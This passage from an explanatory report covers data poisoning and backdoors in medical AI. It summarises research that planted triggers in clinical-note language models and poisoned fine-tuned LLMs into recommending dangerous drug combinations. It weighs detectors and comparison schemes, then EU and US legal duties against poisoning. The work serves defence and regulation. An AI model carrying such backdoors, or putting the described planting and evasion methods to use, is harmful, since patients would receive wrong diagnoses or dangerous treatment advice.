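STRIP is probably prone to false alarms in medicine, like the one for the healthy X-ray in the example. Chest X-rays show the same anatomy in nearly the same position, so a blend of two healthy chests still looks much like a healthy chest, and the model may stay confident without any trigger. If most of the hospital's clean images are normal, STRIP could flag many healthy patients unless the hospital lowered the threshold so far that triggered images passed.

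The original experiments give some support to this concern. Clean photographs had an average entropy of about 1, while clean handwritten digits, which resemble one another more, averaged only 0.2. The digits with the small square were also the only case in which some triggered images went undetected at the 1% setting. The comparison is indirect because the experiments also used different networks for the two datasets.

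In the FIBA tests on skin-lesion images, STRIP caught the white patch but missed FIBA's own trigger. Similarity between the images can't fully explain the miss, since STRIP caught the patch on the same kind of images. Segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, seems harder still. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted STRIP to produce an entropy value for each pixel, tested it on 250 clean and 250 poisoned samples, and reported that it was ineffective.

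A hospital could blend each X-ray only with images of a different diagnosis, such as a healthy chest with a diseased one. It could also measure the entropy of its clean images separately for each diagnosis before choosing a threshold. Even at the intended false-alarm rate of 1%, a hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year would have to review 500 false alarms.

### Backdoors in models that read clinical notes

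In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in four language models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The models were trained on notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The triggers were short strings such as "mn" and "cf". During training, the attack also forced some of the model's attention heads, the parts that weigh each word against the others, to concentrate on the trigger. The attacker therefore needs control of the training program, as a supplier would have.

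The models made the wrong prediction for 88% to 91% of the triggered notes. On ordinary notes, each model's AUROC changed by at most 0.03. One backdoored model was 89.5% accurate on ordinary notes, but accuracy is a weak measure in this test because 88.4% of the patients survived, so always predicting survival would score almost as well. Doctors also use "CF" as an abbreviation for cystic fibrosis, so this trigger could activate the backdoor by accident and expose the attack.

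Lyu and colleagues tested no detector on these models. Lyu's dissertation repeats the experiment and separately presents a detector, TABDet, which feeds a model about 62,600 candidate phrases and looks for abnormal outputs. Its AUROC was 0.98 for sentence classifiers, but those were general language models. The candidate phrases come from Google Books, so they may not include the abbreviations that an attacker would hide in a clinical note.

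Yang and colleagues tested possible detectors on models they had fine-tuned with MIMIC-III notes. The poisoned answers discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary scans. Llama 3.3 recommended a dangerous combination for 5% of patients after fine-tuning on clean answers and for 95% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. The harmful recommendations needed no trigger, so a hospital could find this fault by asking the right ordinary questions.

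| Check | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the adapter's weights | Poisoned adapters tended to have larger weights | Needs a clean adapter for comparison |
| Shrinking the largest weights | Unnecessary X-ray recommendations fell from 100% to 72% | Worked less well on other tasks |
| Rewording the prompt | Average attack success fell by 43% for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama 3.3 | Largely failed when the attacker had trained on reworded prompts |
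| Asking GPT-4 to spot malicious answers | Accuracy below 1% | Guessing should give about 50%, so GPT-4 probably called nearly every malicious answer clean |

Scores on standard medical exams were a weak sign of poisoning. Yang and colleagues describe the clean and poisoned models as scoring at the same level, but in two of their nine comparisons the poisoned model scored more than three standard errors lower. The larger drop was from 67.7% to 61.2%, on questions about research abstracts. A hospital would notice such a drop only if it had a cleanly trained version of the same model to compare it with.

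The quality of a model's writing also doesn't show whether the model has been poisoned. Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, made a biomedical language model insert the wrong drug names into answers about breast cancer. When they did this by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, the answers scored about as well as clean ones on standard measures of fluency and coherence.

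### Comparing models that should agree

Hospitals often monitor a model's average performance after deployment, but a rare trigger barely affects an average. Suppose that 5,000 of the 50,000 X-rays in a year show pneumonia, the model normally detects 93% of these cases, and an attacker places the trigger on 20 of the pneumonia X-rays. Missing all 20 would lower the detection rate from 93% to about 92.6%. Chance alone would typically change the yearly number of detected cases by about 18, so the drop would not stand out.

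Abtahi and colleagues instead propose MEDLEY, a framework that runs several different models on the same patient and shows doctors where they disagree. The hospital first records how often its models disagree in normal use, then looks for unusual patterns, such as a sudden increase in disagreement for one group of patients. For the X-ray scenario, they propose running the current model alongside its two previous versions and models from other vendors. If only one vendor's model disagrees with the rest, that model is suspect. If all the current models agree with each other but not with the older versions, a real change in medical practice is more likely.

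The hospital could not detect the 20 triggered X-rays from the overall disagreement rate. If two models normally disagree on 4% of images, they disagree on 2,000 a year, and chance alone would move that total by about 44. But if the trigger is a patient characteristic and all 20 cases come from a group with 500 X-rays a year, the hospital would expect about 20 disagreements in that group and see about 40, well outside the usual variation.

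Invisible noise added to unrelated patients' images would leave no such pattern. Someone would have to review all 2,020 disagreements, which at one minute each would take about 34 hours a year. A large hospital could manage that. The reviewer would also need to notice that the 20 errors had something in common, or the errors would look like ordinary misses.

MEDLEY remains a proposal. Abtahi and colleagues label all its configurations as unvalidated and have not assessed their computing requirements or clinical feasibility. They list as open questions how many alerts it would produce, what its false-alarm rate would be, and how hard it would be to tell poisoning from ordinary change.

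### Models that fail together

Comparing the answers of different models can reveal a backdoor only if at least one of the models lacks it. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that 50 to 200 institutions would inherit the backdoor in their scenario of a poisoned foundation model. Two products built on that model could have different vendors and local training data, yet both would give the attacker's answer. Their agreement might even make doctors more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

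They argue that models with different architectures and data are unlikely to share identical vulnerabilities. But in *BAPLe++*, a prompt made for MedCLIP kept nearly all its effect on BioMedCLIP, a separately trained model. For such an attack to affect both models, the hospital would have to use the same prompt on each, which could easily happen if it downloaded one prompt to compare them. The duplicates found by the DKFZ team suggest that vendors may also have trained on the same public scans under different dataset names. Lineage records can therefore help a hospital choose a second model independent of the first.

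Comparing a model with its two previous versions can reveal poisoned data only for a limited time. If poisoned data enters version 5, the outputs of versions 3 and 4 can still differ from version 5's. By version 7, all three models contain the poisoned data. With a new version every six months, the hospital would have a year to notice. Keeping one old, well-tested version as a permanent reference would extend that period, although differences between its outputs and the current model's would become harder to interpret as scanners and patients changed.

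## What medical-device and AI rules require

A hospital can choose whether to compare models or keep deployment records, but a company that sells diagnostic software has legal duties. Suppose a company sells a tool that reads chest X-rays and moves suspected pneumonia cases to the top of the radiologist's list. It buys images from several hospitals, builds on a foundation model, retrains the tool every year, and sells it in the European Union and the United States.

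From August 2028, EU law will require a company to keep records of where its training data came from and to have some defence against poisoning. Most of the equivalent US material is guidance, which a company may depart from if it can satisfy the regulator another way. Neither EU nor US law specifically requires a company to hash its training files, sign its datasets or search them for backdoors.

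### When the EU rules take effect

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies to the tool. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. According to a joint FAQ by the EU's AI Board and the MDCG, a group of national medical-device authorities, an AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it (MDCG, 2025). Notified bodies are independent organisations that check products before sale.

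Software that informs a diagnosis normally falls into a class that needs this assessment, so the triage tool is high-risk. A model that a hospital builds for its own use under the MDR's in-house exemption is not high-risk, so the hospital group that trained its own pneumonia model could avoid the AI Act's rules on data origin and poisoning, even though its insiders have the same access to the images.

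The high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Until then, the company mainly has to satisfy the MDR, which requires manufacturers to manage software risks, including information security, and to test their software. Kirchhoff and colleagues point out that the MDR also emphasises documenting the data used for verification and validation. But according to MDCG, it does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The company ought to manage the risk of poisoned data under the general rules, though no MDR provision mentions it.

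Some products will stay outside the AI Act's high-risk rules even after August 2028. If the company sells the first copy of its tool before that date, it can keep selling that model without meeting those rules until it significantly changes the design. The amended article doesn't specify whether yearly retraining counts as such a change. The company could argue that only the weights are new, but a regulator could reply that the weights are most of a neural network's design. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include tools for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

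### Data origin and poisoning in the AI Act

Article 10 covers data governance. It requires the company's practices to address, among other things, the origin of the data, preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, and any gaps that prevent compliance (European Commission, *Article 10*, text as amended in July 2026). The datasets must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". A company that trained on the unverified Kaggle tables could not say where its data came from. Public dataset collections would cause a similar problem, since Kirchhoff and colleagues find that they often leave users to work out the origin of each scan.

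Article 10 does not require a hash, a manifest or a digital signature, so the company could accurately describe 100,000 images from six hospitals and still be unable to show that it trained on those files.

The company must also write technical documentation for the notified body. Its minimum contents, on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, include these items where they apply:

- the provenance of the training data, and how the company obtained and selected it
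- labelling procedures and cleaning methods, with outlier detection as an example
- pretrained systems from third parties, and how the company used or modified them
- changes to the system that the company has planned in advance
- cybersecurity measures
- test logs and reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible

Spectral signatures are a form of outlier detection, so the company could report such a scan under cleaning methods, but it could also report a search for blurred images there. The signatures on test reports, in the last item, identify who is responsible for each report. They don't protect the dataset, and Annex IV doesn't require them to be cryptographic. Small and medium-sized companies may provide all of this information in a simplified form.

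According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning here means tampering with pretrained components, so the duty extends to the tool's foundation model. Article 15 does not specify a test, detection rate or trigger size. A company could present a clustering scan as its detection measure even if the scan would miss an attack in which poisoned samples made up half a class, as one did on CIFAR-10.

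Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". A technician with a valid login, or a contractor the company hired to label images, is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. The sentence on poisoning has no such limit, so the sensible reading includes insiders, but the company's lawyers might read it differently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) also identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is meant to inform the standards and benchmarks that will supply the detail.

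Annex VII of the AI Act lets a notified body examine more than the company's paperwork. It can access the training and test data where relevant and, as a last resort, the trained model and its parameters. The Omnibus keeps these powers for medical devices. An assessor could therefore run activation clustering on the images or trigger inversion on the model, though no rule requires this.

The company will also need written agreements with suppliers of models and components that set out the information and technical access it needs to comply. Anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the company builds on a free X-ray encoder from a public repository, the uploader may owe it no information, but the company must still meet its own duties under Articles 10 and 15.

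Under the Omnibus, products that meet certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so this provision doesn't apply to the triage tool.

### A possible move into device law

These duties could change before they apply. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where companies may skip an AI Act requirement because product law protects people equally well. Skipping the poisoning requirement would be hard to justify under the present MDR, which does not mention poisoning.

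A revision of the MDR could have a larger effect. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes an expert from the certification company TÜV SÜD, who says the Commission's proposal would effectively move the AI Act's requirements for medical devices into the MDR's annex. The European Parliament sought a similar arrangement in the Omnibus. But the Council, which represents national governments, wanted both laws to apply in parallel and prevailed, according to the trade association MedTech Europe. The association now sees the MDR revision as the main way to change this.

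Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed Parliament's version, arguing that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. Whether that happens depends on which AI Act requirements lawmakers copy into medical-device law. The Omnibus made such a move for machinery, but it orders the Commission to reproduce the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, among others, in machinery law by August 2028. A similar order for medical devices would preserve the duty to address poisoning, but it could omit the article on supplier agreements, which the machinery order does not list.

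RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version largely keeps the Commission's proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a final text.

### US device law and FDA guidance

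Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The company must give the FDA a plan for handling security flaws after sale and maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device "and related systems" are secure. It must also release patches and submit a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

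Section 524B doesn't mention training data. The FDA interprets "related systems" to include update servers, so it could plausibly ask about a training server too. But the software list need not include the datasets or their hashes. The voluntary G7 guidance on AI inventories would add both.

Two FDA guidance documents, neither binding, fill in some of the detail. The premarket cybersecurity guidance recommends threat modelling, penetration testing and cryptographic checks on software and updates. The cryptographic checks would stop an intruder from installing a doctored model at a hospital, but a model that the company had trained on poisoned images would pass them. The January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists data poisoning as a threat and recommends that companies describe their data sources, how they established the correct labels, and how they kept test data separate.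 A final version could change that wording.

| Record or check | EU, from August 2028 | US |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of training data | Mandatory | Recommended in the FDA's 2025 draft |
| List of software components | Mandatory in part, within the technical documentation | Mandatory |
| Hashes or signatures for training files | Not specifically required | Not specifically required |
| Authentication of software updates | General security duty, method left open | Recommended by the FDA |
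| Measures against data poisoning | Mandatory "where appropriate" | General security duty; the 2025 draft names the threat |
| A particular poisoning test | None | None |

### Retraining without a new approval

Each year's retraining adds new images, which an attacker could use to poison the tool. In the US, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new FDA submission. Section 515C of the same act lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test them, and what risks they bring. The company can then release later versions without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

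EU guidance takes a similar approach. RAPS reports that, in MDCG's view, changes a notified body has assessed in advance are not "substantial modifications", the kind that require a new assessment. MDCG adds that they should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either.

A contractor's false labels could therefore enter the third year's version without any regulator approving that version. The notified body's regular audits might cover the retraining records, but they don't replace a review of the new data. The plan's performance tests probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

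The company could write data checks into the plan. Before each retraining, for example, it could verify signed manifests from every hospital, compare label counts with the previous year's, and scan the new images for unusual clusters. The law doesn't require these steps, but once they are part of an approved US plan, the company must complete them to release the new version under that plan.

### Advice from security agencies and the health sector

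In May 2025, the NSA and its partners issued guidance on AI data security that is more specific than any of these laws. Its advice on provenance records, hashes and signed revisions would fit the triage tool, but the guidance covers AI in general and does not bind device makers.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's Cybersecurity Working Group, a coalition of more than 400 health-care organisations, previewed its own AI guidance in November 2025. According to Tamang's summary, the guidance identifies model poisoning, data corruption and adversarial attacks as threats to AI-enabled medical devices that require dedicated incident response and secure design. This guidance is also voluntary, but a hospital could make either document binding on the company by writing its recommendations into the purchase contract.

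US federal policy in 2026 has focused on access to security tools. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, obtain these tools. It also directs them to consider whether federal grants could pay for advanced AI vulnerability detection. Tamang notes that the order does not mention data poisoning. A grant might still pay for a scanner that a small hospital couldn't otherwise afford.

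### Whether privacy law hides poisoning

Some attacks can be detected only by comparing many patients or many hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues argue that the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) make such comparisons harder, so rules that protect patients also help attackers, which they call a paradox. They write in one place that these laws "may" complicate detection and in another that they substantially delay it, but the delays are estimates for hypothetical attacks.

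Both laws contain provisions for quality, safety and security work.

| Search | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital compares its own patients' notes or X-rays | Allows it for quality improvement, patient safety and audits, without patients' authorisation | Allows it if the hospital has a legal ground for using health data, which may depend on national law |
| A contractor combines records from several hospitals | Allows "data aggregation" for the hospitals' own operations, under a contract with each | Requires a legal ground for each hospital and usually a formal risk assessment |
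| A hospital sends suspicious cases to the manufacturer | Allows it for the safety or quality of an FDA-regulated product | Allows it where device-safety law supplies a ground, with no more data than necessary |

The argument is therefore weak for a single US hospital. If recruits had recited scripted histories to its doctors, the hospital could lawfully search all its notes for near-identical accounts. HIPAA generally limits such a search to the minimum necessary information, but finding repeated histories can reasonably require many patients' notes.

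HIPAA also contains something close to a checksum rule. Its security provisions require hospitals to protect electronic patient records from improper alteration and to examine activity in the systems that hold them. They also list electronic mechanisms to confirm that nobody has altered a record without authority, but this measure has traditionally been "addressable", meaning a hospital may use a reasonable alternative or document why it doesn't need one. In January 2025 the US government proposed removing nearly all such flexibility. The provisions protect identifiable records, so they no longer apply once the hospital has properly de-identified the X-rays for the company.

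The GDPR is a greater obstacle, especially across borders. One of its recitals accepts network and information security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. But public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, and processing health data requires an additional ground. The GDPR provides one for the quality and safety of health care and medical devices, but it depends on EU or national law that sets out safeguards. The same search could therefore be lawful for a hospital in one country and unlawful for a hospital in another.

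The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to hospitals that use such systems. Bias checks might reveal some attacks, because a backdoor that made a tool miss pneumonia in one ethnic group would look like bias. But Article 4a bars other parties from accessing the data and requires its deletion once the developer has corrected the bias. An investigator who later suspected sabotage might find the evidence gone, unless the hospital had kept the original records on another legal ground.

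Many checks for poisoned data don't need patients' names. Activation clustering works on de-identified images, and hospitals can compute perceptual hashes on site and share only the hashes. Scripted histories are harder to check this way because de-identification may remove the dates and places that would connect them. If 300 recruits visited 30 hospitals, each hospital would see about ten similar notes and might well miss them. US hospitals could hire one contractor to search all 30 sets of notes together, while European hospitals would first need a legal ground for each set.
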